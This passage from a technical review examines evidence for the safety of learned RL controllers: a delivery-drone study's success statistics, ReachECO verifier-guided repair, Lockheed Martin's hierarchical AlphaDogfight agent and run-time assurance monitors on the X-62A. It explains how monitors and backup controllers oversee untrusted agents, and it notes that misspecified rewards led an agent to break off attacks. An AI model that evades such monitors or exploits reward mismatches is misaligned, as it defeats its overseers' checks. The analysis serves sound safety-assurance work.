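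Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second (about 16 kilometres per hour).

The success rates are for passing one tree, but a drone flying through a forest must pass many. If each pass succeeded 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the drone would get past ten trees on only 60 per cent of its flights. At the lower bound of 78 per cent, it would do so on about 9 per cent. Even the perfect results in calm air are consistent with a drone that gets past ten trees on only 22 per cent of its flights.

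More runs would have been easy to add, because the tests took place in simulation. By the formula for failure-free runs, 299 such runs would support a success rate of 99 per cent per tree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, cites a team that performs 50 rollouts per condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, used 10,000 per condition in a procedure for testing policies whose internals the tester cannot see, and divided the accepted risk among the conditions. Dividing the risk among the drone's three lowest wind speeds reduces the bounds from 86 and 78 per cent to 81 and 73.

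The definition of success is an even bigger problem. In calm air with one tree, the drone broke the 0.25-metre separation rule, which the study itself defines as a hazard, yet all 20 runs counted as successes. The breach caused no collision in a calm simulation, but the margin is meant to allow for conditions such as gusts, unseen branches and errors in the drone's estimate of its position.

GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if the policy misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. One of their simulated cars completed its task in all 10,000 runs but had a failure rate of 19.5 per cent, because it exceeded its safety limit in that share of them. If one of the drone's 20 calm runs broke the separation rule, counting this way would leave 19 successes and a lower bound of 78 per cent.

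Senczyszyn and colleagues also calculated a penalty that grows from zero at 0.25 metres to 5 at contact. Graded scores like this can get more information from a small number of runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which researchers needed 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference between policies, but only 18 with a continuous score.

### Arriving at the first tree

The testers chose the starting state of every avoidance run. In a real mission, the drone's earlier flight determines its speed and direction when it reaches the first tree, and it may reach the next one while still swerving. At its limit of 15 metres per second, it covers 10 metres in two-thirds of a second. A network that reliably avoids trees from a slow start may not have time to avoid them at full speed.

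The same network flies every phase, so the drone does not switch policies between phases, but each phase must still end in a state from which the next can start. Unlike the labyrinth's subtasks, the phases have no entry and exit conditions that would let testers check this.

Since the network can fly the whole mission, testers could record the states in which it approaches its first tree and start the avoidance tests from those states, as with the labyrinth's rooms.

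Interactions between disturbances are harder to cover. RL-STPA lists eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, slow motors, wind and fog. Testing five levels of each in every combination would require 390,625 combinations, or 7.8 million runs at 20 per combination. The published avoidance results vary only the wind and the number of trees, one at a time. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a related study of drone landing, found that combined disturbances increased failure rates by up to 60 per cent in policies without appropriate training.

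### Retraining after a failure

Developers who find a failure can restrict when the system may operate, as the wind limit does, or change the policy. Senczyszyn and colleagues retrained their policy. After the original training, they added stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results for a future paper.

The only published result appears to be an earlier one, in slides from September 2025. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, reported that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent. They did not give the number of runs. If it was again 20, the improvement is very unlikely to be chance, but the lower bound on the new policy's success rate is only 78 per cent. They also described the calm runs as maintaining the minimum separation,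 which the later paper contradicts.

If developers train a drone at the same wind speeds that they use for testing, the tests no longer show how it copes with unfamiliar wind. Testers would need to add other wind speeds and gusts. Retraining may also change the network's behaviour in calm air or during landing, so they would need to test all three phases again.

### Repair guided by a verifier

A verifier can help developers make a much smaller change. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, a program that changes a controller only where a proof of its safety fails. It works with controllers that divide the possible states into a grid of cells and take one fixed action in each cell. As in other multi-step proofs, the verifier tracks the reachable states from one decision to the next, here as a set of boxes. If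 a box could lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for another action in that box that avoids the danger.
2. If there is none, it goes back one decision and looks for an action that leaves a safe choice in every box that could follow. It goes back further if necessary.
3. It combines the repairs, choosing one action for each cell and staying close to the original controller where it can. Separate repairs may require different actions in the same cell, in which case it may have to search further back.
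4. It changes the controller in those cells and resumes the verification from the earliest decision that the change affects.

A collision may become unavoidable several decisions before it happens, so ReachECO has to examine earlier decisions. In one test, a car follows another and can brake at 100 metres per second squared, roughly ten times harder than a real car. If it is closing at 20 metres per second, it needs 20² / (2 × 100) = 2 metres to avoid a collision. At 1.9 metres, no action can prevent a collision, so the repair has to change an earlier action.

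Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for this car, and the car collided in 12 to 33 per cent of 1,000 rollouts. After the repairs, the verifier proved that the car would never collide under any of the five controllers from any starting state in the region it examined. The average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

For comparison, the researchers retrained a controller five times with a reward for keeping its distance. After 200,000 more steps, as many as in the original training, every version still had some collisions, and some earned substantially less reward. The comparison somewhat favours ReachECO, because the retrained controllers were ordinary neural networks, and because when ReachECO had no more information about danger than they did, its only alternative action was full braking, which was a useful hint in this task.

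Kresse and colleagues also repeatedly retrained the grid controllers on the failures that the verifier found, until the proof succeeded. These controllers became safe too, but their actions changed in about 97 per cent of states, compared with 8 per cent for ReachECO when both methods were given in advance the states from which a collision was unavoidable.

A smaller change keeps more of the earlier test evidence valid. The repaired controller would behave identically in any recorded test run that never entered a repaired cell, so testers would need to repeat only the runs that entered one. After ordinary retraining, they would have to repeat every run.

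The verifier can also find problems that sampling misses. In another test, a car steered around two obstacles in 1,000 rollouts without a failure. That supports a failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but the verifier found a possible violation three steps after the start. ReachECO fixed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells. Some of these cells were in regions that the rollouts almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair had removed a rare failure or a false alarm, since the verifier's boxes also contain states that the car can never reach.

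ReachECO in its present form could not repair the delivery drone. The drone uses an ordinary neural network instead of a grid, and ReachECO's tests involved systems with only two or four state variables. A quadcopter's position, orientation and rates of motion make 12 variables, before any laser readings. A grid that divided each of them into 20 intervals would have about 4 quadrillion cells. ReachECO also needs equations for the system's motion, and those in its tests include no wind. A verifier for the drone would have to allow for every wind up to some limit, which would make the boxes larger and the proof harder. If the proof succeeded, it would cover every wind speed up to that limit, including those between the five that Senczyszyn and colleagues tested.

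## The hierarchical air-combat agent of the AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, eight teams entered programs in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Lockheed Martin's entry, PHANG-MAN, came second. Its lower level consisted of three subtask policies that could each fly a simulated F-16, and its upper level, the policy selector, chose which one flew the aircraft. Both levels were learned, whereas in the labyrinth and on the simulated satellites only one was, and the developers could rely on a computed plan or conventional software for the other.

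The contest was about dogfighting, which is combat between aircraft close enough to see each other. Each match set one F-16 against another for up to five minutes. The simulator did not model bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres). At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

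(3,000 − d) / 2,500

so close shots counted most. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, a limit known as the hard deck.

### Three policies and a selector

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's design. The subtask policies set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. They all receive the same observations, which include the motion of both aircraft, the distance and angles between them, the positions of the F-16's own control surfaces, and recent changes in many of these values. The policies were trained with different rewards and from different starting states.

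| Policy | Main reward | Starting states in training |
|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and closing in | Half random, half with one aircraft already in the other's firing zone |
| Aggressive shooter | Aiming at the opponent from any side, with more reward for closer shots | All with one aircraft already in the other's firing zone |
| Conservative shooter | Aiming at the opponent from any side, with equal reward at most distances | All with one aircraft already in the other's firing zone |

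All three also received penalties for being in the opponent's sights and for flying too low.

The selector chooses a policy 10 times a second. Its observations leave out accelerations and control-surface positions. It scores each policy, and the one with the highest score flies the aircraft until the next decision. The selector's reward depends mostly on shots made and received, with smaller terms for aiming and altitude.

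The selector also gives more weight to distant rewards than the subtask policies do. Both levels use a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, but in 10 seconds the selector makes 100 decisions and a subtask policy makes 500. A reward 10 seconds away therefore keeps 37 per cent of its value for the selector and less than 1 per cent for a subtask policy.

Each of these policies can fight a whole match alone, whereas a labyrinth policy only crosses one room. They have no entry or exit conditions, so the selector may activate any of them in any state and replace it a tenth of a second later. A five-minute match therefore allows almost 3,000 handovers.

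### One level at a time

Lockheed Martin trained the subtask policies first, for up to a month each. It then froze their weights and trained the selector for up to a week. Pope and colleagues chose this order so that the subtask policies would not change while the selector was learning.

Both levels of the agent learn with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm that maximises the expected sum of r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action (a measure of how unpredictable it is), and α sets the weight given to entropy. The policy therefore keeps varying its actions where several have similar expected rewards, which helps it explore, and becomes more predictable where one action is clearly better.

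The first opponents were easy scripted programs. Once the agent was winning more than half its matches, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN and individual subtask policies. The agent trained against 30 opponents in all, as well as against itself, and training concentrated on the opponents that were difficult for it to beat.

### What the simulator supplied

The simulator gave the agent the opponent's position, speed, orientation and rotation rates without sensor noise. The subtask policies also received the opponent's angle of attack, the angle at which its wings met the air. A real fighter would have to estimate these quantities from radar and cameras, with errors and gaps. The simulator also idealized the gun, so pointing at the opponent was enough to damage it. Pope and colleagues list imperfect and partial information among the features to add before using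 the method on aircraft.

The team found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million when run on a different type of graphics processor. Over thousands of decisions, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. In response, the team trained the policies with inputs cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two.

Rounding makes such differences rarer but does not eliminate them, because two nearly equal numbers can fall on either side of a cut-off. If the actions were spread evenly, a difference of one millionth would change about 1 in 10,000 values after cutting to two decimals. A full match contains 60,000 control values, so about six would still differ. Simulated matches used as evidence would therefore need to be run on the flight hardware.

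### The record before the final

The team built 13 versions of the hierarchical agent and tested each in 300 matches, 100 against each of three opponents. Version 9b, which the team entered in the final, won 191, lost 57 and drew 52. Two of the opponents were the aggressive and conservative shooters flying alone, and 9b beat them 65–16 and 62–26, with the rest drawn. This suggests that switching between policies worked better than using either shooter throughout.

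The third policy's contribution is less clear. Versions with two subtask policies scored between 52 and 95 (wins minus losses), and versions with three scored between 91 and 134, but the team also changed rewards, starting states and training times between versions. In the closest comparison, between versions 6 and 7, adding the conservative shooter and changing the selector's reward raised the score from 95 to 111. If the matches were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 21 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

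Pope and colleagues also plotted the selector's choices. In one match against the conservative shooter, PHANG-MAN started with an advantage, overshot its opponent after about 10 seconds, and won by keeping it in its sights from about 22 to 26 seconds into the match. The selector used a very different mix of policies against a randomly manoeuvring aircraft than against a copy of PHANG-MAN, which shows that it responded to its opponent. The team would have had to replay a match with a different choice to find out whether a particular switch mattered.

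### Second place and a 5–0 win

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, was second after two days of matches against the organisers' programs and the other teams. On the third day it won its semi-final but lost the championship to a program from Heron Systems, a small defence contractor. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reported that Heron's program beat a human F-16 pilot in the public finale. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset, in which an icon pointed to the opponent when it was out of view.

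In the championship, PHANG-MAN scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's program but from farther away, so each did less damage. It tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while Heron's program kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect that PHANG-MAN did this because they had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten in training, which made long fights normal. They also gave the agent no information about its opponent's health, so it could not tell when one more shot would win.

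Their published reward formulas suggest another cause, which they do not discuss. The selector received almost no reward for close shots, even though the contest scored these most highly:

| Distance | Damage per second | Reward for shooting, share of maximum | Penalty for being shot at, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 1.00 | Less than 0.1% | 95% |
| 800 feet | 0.88 | 2% | 100% |
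| 1,000 feet | 0.80 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,500 feet | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |

The subtask policies had a similar cut-off. In a head-on approach inside 800 feet, PHANG-MAN therefore risked a large loss of training reward for almost no possible gain, so breaking off was sensible. This is a validation problem because the training reward did not match the contest.

Contest wins are evidence of performance but do not verify the agent. Five wins in five matches support a win rate above 55 per cent against that pilot under those conditions, at 95 per cent confidence. They do not show how often the agent would break a safety rule. DARPA (2020) quoted Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, as saying that the trials were about increasing trust in AI whichever side won. Pilots may reasonably trust a program more after losing to it, but an acceptance authority would still need a list of requirements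 and evidence that the agent meets each one.

The hard deck is the contest rule closest to a safety requirement. Version 9b lost none of its 300 test matches by breaking it. By the formula for failure-free runs, this supports a rate of such losses below 1 per cent per match against those three opponents. The estimate is probably too favourable, because the team chose 9b for having the best results in these same tests. Across all 13 versions, the agent lost 30 of 3,900 matches by flying too low.

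### How two learned levels affect the evidence

Those 30 losses occurred even though training had penalised every subtask policy for flying too low. Pope and colleagues gave the selector its own altitude penalty because certain sequences of policies could bring the aircraft down even when each policy avoided the deck alone. For example, one policy may enter a steep dive from which it can recover, but the selector may switch halfway down to a policy that has never practised that recovery. Testing each policy alone would not reveal this failure.

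The selector also determines the states in which the subtask policies take over. Both shooters trained only from starts with one aircraft already in the other's firing zone, but the selector can activate them when the aircraft are far apart. Their training matches would have included some such states, though not necessarily the ones the selector produces. Testers could start subtask tests from handover states recorded in complete matches, as with the labyrinth's rooms. Unlike a labyrinth, however, a new opponent can lead the aircraft into states that none of the recorded matches contain.

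Retraining a subtask policy also makes the selector's experience out of date, and versions 2 and 5 give a rough idea of the effect. The only listed difference between them is that the control-zone policy trained for two weeks instead of one. The overall score rose from 56 to 77, but the score against one of the three opponents fell from 38 to 35. Differences of this size are again within the range of chance, so even 300 complete matches were not enough to establish whether the extra week of training had improved the whole agent.

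Freezing the lower level at least lets developers test its policies once and know that the same networks will fly later. If both levels keep learning, nobody can be sure in advance that training will converge.

### When two levels learn together

Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it does settle under certain conditions. They study a two-level version of feudal learning, in which the upper level sets a goal every T steps. Both use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step, the lower level corrects its estimate:

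Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the step size α sets how much of that difference the algorithm corrects. The upper level uses the same rule with its own step size β, but its actions are goals and its reward is the discounted total over T steps.

The proof shows that both tables converge to their optimal values with probability 1 and that the estimates never grow without limit. It makes these assumptions:

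- There are finitely many states, actions and goals, and the rewards are bounded.
- Each level learns from data collected with its current policy, and the policy changes smoothly as the estimates change. This rules out the common "epsilon-greedy" method, which usually takes the best-looking action and so changes abruptly when another overtakes it.
- Both step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough for the algorithm to correct any initial error. β must shrink faster, so that β/α also approaches zero.
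- Each level tries every option in every state infinitely often, while coming closer and closer to always choosing the best one.
- The policies approach a fixed limit when the value estimates are scaled up, a technical condition that the proof needs for stability.

The argument depends on the ratio of the step sizes. The upper level learns ever more slowly relative to the lower level, so it stays almost fixed while the lower level finds its best response. The upper level can then learn as if the lower level always gave that best response. In a small grid world, Manenti and Iannelli found that increasing β sped up learning at first, but setting it too high kept the system from reaching the best policy.

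PHANG-MAN does not meet these assumptions. Its states are continuous, it uses neural networks instead of tables, and soft actor-critic reuses data collected with earlier policies. Lockheed Martin finished training the lower level before starting on the upper level, which resembles an extreme version of the same idea. But in the proof, the lower level keeps learning in the states that the upper level creates, which Lockheed Martin's frozen policies could not do.

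Convergence would not verify the agent either. The theorem describes the limit of endless training and does not bound the error after a month. It also concerns only the best policy for the chosen rewards, so an agent that converged perfectly under the rewards in the table above could still break off a winning attack at 800 feet.

### A commander for several aircraft

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), from the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and the defence agency Armasuisse, applies staged training to teams of aircraft. Its simulation has two types of aircraft. One is more agile and carries rockets, and the other has a longer-range cannon. Each type has a fight policy and an escape policy. A learned commander policy assigns each aircraft to escape or to attack one of its two nearest opponents. It issues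 new assignments after at most 10 simulation steps, or sooner if something important happens, such as the loss of an aircraft.

The fight policies trained in two-against-two battles, first against stationary aircraft, then against random and scripted ones, and finally against earlier versions of themselves. The escape policies trained against scripted opponents and then against the finished fight policies. The researchers froze all four policies before training the commander in three-against-three battles. The opposing aircraft had no commander and chose at random whether to fight, doing so about three-quarters of the time.

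The researchers tested 16 versions of the commander in 1,000 battles each. The best one won 63.7 per cent, and removing or changing its features lowered the win rate:

| Commander | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version | 63.7% | 16.2% | 20.1% |
| No extra reward for well-timed orders | 55.9% | 20.2% | 23.9% |
| Cannot choose which opponent to attack | 53.5% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Observes three opponents instead of two | 48.2% | 26.3% | 25.5% |

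The last result is surprising, because a commander that observes three opponents could ignore the third. Its win rate must be lower because training failed to find a better policy, which probably also explains the labyrinth's ceiling of 0.88. The researchers also report that the hierarchy beat a monolithic policy, but that policy trained only against scripted opponents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hierarchy.

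Selmonaj and colleagues then tested the commander outside its training conditions. It won more than half of its battles when both sides had the same number of aircraft, from two to five. With two aircraft against four, or three against five, wins, losses and draws were roughly equally common. Most battles of 10 against 10 and 15 against 15 ended in draws, even with twice as much time. When the opponents always fought, the win rate in three-against-three battles fell to nearly 50 per cent and losses increased. The commander's success therefore depended partly on facing opponents that sometimes fled at random.

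The team also found that when its aircraft heavily outnumbered the other side's, those ordered to fight sometimes fled and left the map. The researchers suggest that the policies had trained too little in such uneven battles. A commander can give the correct order in this situation and still lose the aircraft, because the order to fight produces fighting only in states similar to those the policy trained in.

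A policy with a high win rate can also behave in ways that a customer would reject. The fight policy's reward included a penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft. When the researchers penalised the victim as well, friendly kills fell slightly but draws increased, so they kept the original reward. That choice makes sense if the aim is to win simulated battles, but an air force would probably set a separate limit on friendly kills.

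The simulator keeps every aircraft at a constant altitude and gives perfect information. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to three dimensions, using F-16 and A-4 aircraft and the same flight-dynamics software as the AlphaDogfight Trials. They trained policies to engage, attack and defend in one-against-one battles, then kept those policies fixed while training commanders to choose among them in three-against-three battles. Each policy observes only the nearest enemy, so the one flying the aircraft has no information about a second enemy approaching from behind. Only the commander can respond, by switching to another policy with the same limitation.

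## Learned agents flown on the X-62A test aircraft

In December 2022, a little over two years after the AlphaDogfight final, learned agents flew a real fighter, the X-62A. Also known as VISTA, it is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other types of aircraft, and an upgrade that year allowed learned software to fly it. According to Space War's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), a copy of DARPA's announcement, DARPA had planned to try the agents on small-scale aircraft first but saved a year or more by skipping that stage.

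The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. According to The Aviationist, AFRL's own agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials, dogfought simulated opponents. Dogfights against human-piloted F-16s followed in September 2023.

### Whether any of the agents was hierarchical

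No public source establishes that any of these agents was hierarchical. DARPA named four developers of the ACE agents (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) but did not describe the agents' internal design. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, written by one of the company's engineers, describes reinforcement learning against a league of increasingly capable opponents, with millions of simulated dogfights a day, but does not mention any division into levels.

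PHANG-MAN, the hierarchical agent from the contest, was not among the agents flown in 2022 and 2023. In February 2026 its developer, Lockheed Martin, announced the first test in which one of the company's AI systems directly controlled the X-62A. The company has not said whether that agent is hierarchical.

The ACE agents' task resembles a single subtask in a hierarchy. In the programme's concept, an agent would fight at close range while the human pilot did the upper level's job of managing the larger battle. The flights are still relevant to learned hierarchies because the system that kept the X-62A safe did not depend on the agent's internal workings.

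### Run-time assurance, step by step

Run-time assurance lets an aircraft use a controller that nobody has verified. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, a paper with AFRL co-authors, describe an untrusted controller, a backup controller and the logic that switches between them. In a typical design, the following happens many times a second:

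1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, issues a command.
2. A monitor reads the aircraft's state and works out how close it is to a limit.
3. The monitor applies a switching condition, which should be true while the backup can still keep the aircraft within the limit.
4. If the condition is true, the command goes through. If it is about to become false, the trusted backup takes control and flies a simple recovery, such as rolling level and pulling up.

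Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude and the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. The backup needs one second to roll the wings level, and then gives the aircraft a net upward acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. The recovery uses up

100 × 1 + 100² / (2 × 20) = 350 metres

A monitor that checks 10 times a second must also allow for the 10 metres the aircraft descends before the next check, so it should switch no lower than 360 metres above the floor.

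With a fixed threshold of 360 metres, an aircraft descending at 150 metres per second would go through the floor, because it needs about 713 metres to recover. The monitor would also take control away from the agent in level flight 300 metres above the floor, where the aircraft is in no danger. Miller and colleagues find both faults in existing designs, which are usually too conservative and can in principle still permit violations. They use reinforcement learning to find a switching rule that leaves the untrusted controller in charge for longer while still guaranteeing safety.

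*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that a monitor should be easier to build than the controller it watches, because predicting whether an aircraft will be safe over the next short period is far simpler than flying it from its origin to its destination. The developers then have to verify the monitor and the backup controller, but not the neural network. Unlike a shield, which replaces individual choices, the backup keeps control until the danger has passed.

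### Safety trips and safety pilots

The X-62A had a system of this kind long before anyone installed a neural network on it. The Test Pilot School uses the aircraft to test experimental flight-control software, which may be faulty. The Air Current reports that its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits and were proven in the late 1990s. The 2022 upgrade did not change them. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to a human safety pilot.

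Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in the ACE tests. He told The Air Current that after a trip, things still seem to be going wrong at first and then slowly improve. He also said that every flight test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. That is a strong claim for an aircraft controlled by software he called completely unproven, and it depends on the trips and the safety pilot.

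The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Automatic trips may still have occurred, but the Air Force has not published a count of them.

A safety pilot offers less protection in a nose-to-nose pass. Kohler gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, leaving the pilot very little time to notice a mistake and turn away. The tests therefore also needed rules that ended an engagement earlier. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among these "knock-it-off" criteria.

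### From defensive turns to nose-to-nose passes

Before its agents could fly, they had to pass Shield AI's tests in a detailed physics simulation and then on real aircraft hardware on the ground. Shield AI expected an agent to win more than 90 per cent of the matches it started with an advantage and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agent moved the controls.

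Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that the earlier simulations had no rules to stop agents from exceeding the F-16's structural limits, and that the teams added these rules shortly before the live flights. An agent trained without them could win by turning harder than the real airframe can bear, so its simulated wins would be weak evidence of how it would perform in the aircraft.

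The flight tests started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements. This order limits the danger from a mistake, since a defending aircraft is mostly trying to get away from the other one. The team went from first installing live agents to flying dogfights against human pilots in less than a year, with 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

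The Air Force and DARPA have not said who won. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, declined to give the results because they were classified. The public evidence therefore concerns safety and includes almost nothing about how well the agents fought.

### Differences between simulation and flight

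Hefron said after the first flights that the team had met no major problems but had seen "some differences" from the simulated results. DARPA's announcement does not list them. Shield AI describes one from its own tests, in which pilots noticed that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance from the opponent. Engineers built this rule into the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

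This was a validation problem, because the agent was doing what its training had rewarded and the pilots supplied a requirement that the developers had not thought of.

The test conditions were also narrow. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the teams preparing for flight had to work with fixed observations, actions, tasks and training methods. At that time the X-62A had no real-world sensors for the agents to use, and the tests covered only air-to-air combat, with no uncooperative adversaries.

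### A gradual switch

Flights in September 2024 measured more precisely how a model can differ from the aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a form of run-time assurance that gradually blends in the backup. The untrusted controller was a human pilot, whom the team told to try to break the limits. The method is also meant for AI agents, but these flights did not include one.

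Their program, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup took over immediately. The backup is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails records the smallest safety margin on this predicted path, h, and also checks that the path ends in a state from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. If h is zero or more, the aircraft can still recover. Guardrails then mixes the two sets of commands:

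command = (1−λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup starts to affect the command. If h is in feet and β is 0.005, a predicted margin of 600 feet gives the backup a weight of 5 per cent, and a margin of 140 feet gives it about 50 per cent. If the pilot pushes the nose down at the 140-foot margin by commanding 0.5 g while the backup commands 2 g, the aircraft receives a command of 1.25 g. At a margin of zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

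Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft starting in a recoverable state will remain in one. The proof uses a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point flying through still air.

The pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and turned it away from a forbidden area while the pilot was trying to bank towards it. However, the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The designers had enforced this limit by capping the commanded g-force at 4 g, because in their simplified model the aircraft approaches the commanded value smoothly and never exceeds it. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the simplified actuator model, and suggest either a lower cap or a more detailed model.

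The paper nevertheless counts all 14 scenarios as successes, much as the delivery-drone study did with flights that broke its separation rule. The overshoots were probably harmless, but a customer with a strict limit would have to count them as violations.

When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The designers could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority, but they wanted the pilot to keep some. Blending poses a further risk with a learned agent because it changes how the aircraft responds to commands. Near a limit, an agent trained without the filter would be flying an aircraft that behaved differently from the one in its simulator.

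### Missile evasion and live sensors

Two test campaigns announced in 2026 addressed some of the earlier gaps. In HAVE REMY, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin developed an agent to evade missiles. The Aviationist reports that the agent flew more than 100 test points (planned trials), and that engineers could test updates and send them to the aircraft within hours. The team also tested algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Lockheed Martin described the match as robust. Its published account does not give the share of missiles the agent evaded.

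In HAVE HEAT, flown in April 2026, an agent used data from a real sensor, whereas PHANG-MAN had received its opponent's exact position and speed from the simulator. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the X-62A carried an infrared pod, which tracked the heat of a T-38 jet. In eight flights, the agent used this data 27 times to steer the X-62A into position for an intercept. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that real sensor data is noisy, ambiguous and incomplete, and that test aircraft usually avoid this problem by using simulated targets.

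Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful but does not say how many the team attempted. If all the attempts succeeded and were independent, 27 intercepts would support a success rate above 89 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But intercepts on the same flight share weather, sensor and target, so they may not be independent. If each of the eight flights counts as one independent trial, the bound drops to 69 per cent. Either figure would apply only to similar intercepts against a T-38 taking part in the test.

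*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a Test Pilot School release on EIN Presswire, describes a parallel campaign called HAVE HOLIDAYS. The campaign added an agent from another developer and tested new safety rules that keep an agent within limits set by the user. With these rules, monitoring covers not only what the airframe can withstand but also limits such as the borders of a test range.

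Learned agents are also moving to aircraft closer to those in service. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown an F-16 from the VENOM programme, which adds an autonomy kit to standard fighters without changing their core software. The pilot flips a switch to move between human and AI control. DARPA does not say whether the kit includes an equivalent of the X-62A's safety trips.

### Bad decisions within the limits

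A monitor can enforce a physical limit without using any information about how the agent works. An altitude floor would have stopped PHANG-MAN's dives below the hard deck whichever sequence of subtask policies had caused them. This makes run-time assurance attractive for learned hierarchies, which have too many possible sequences to test.

But a poor mission decision may not break any limit. Suppose an agent has to protect a transport aircraft from two attackers. It chases the first for 50 kilometres, flying smoothly at a safe altitude and within its g-limits, and the second shoots down the transport. None of the X-62A's 200 limits would have prevented this. A limit on the distance from the transport would have, and the user-set limits in HAVE HOLIDAYS might allow such a rule. However, a limit tight enough to prevent every bad chase would also prevent some good ones.

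The safety pilot is the only part of the X-62A's system that can recognise an unexpected bad decision, and an uncrewed aircraft has no one on board to do this. AFRL has already flown learned agents on one uncrewed aircraft, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that the algorithms had matured partly on X-62A flights. The trips and physical limits can be carried over to such an aircraft, but someone on the ground would have to do the safety pilot's job of judging the agent's decisions, or the mission would have to fly without that check.

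### Which version the flights tested

The 100,000 lines of changes average almost 4,800 per flight. Johns Hopkins APL, which built the software that connects the agents to the aircraft, says it coordinated changes for every ACE flight test from late 2022, including changes to the agents, the control laws and the aircraft's onboard software.

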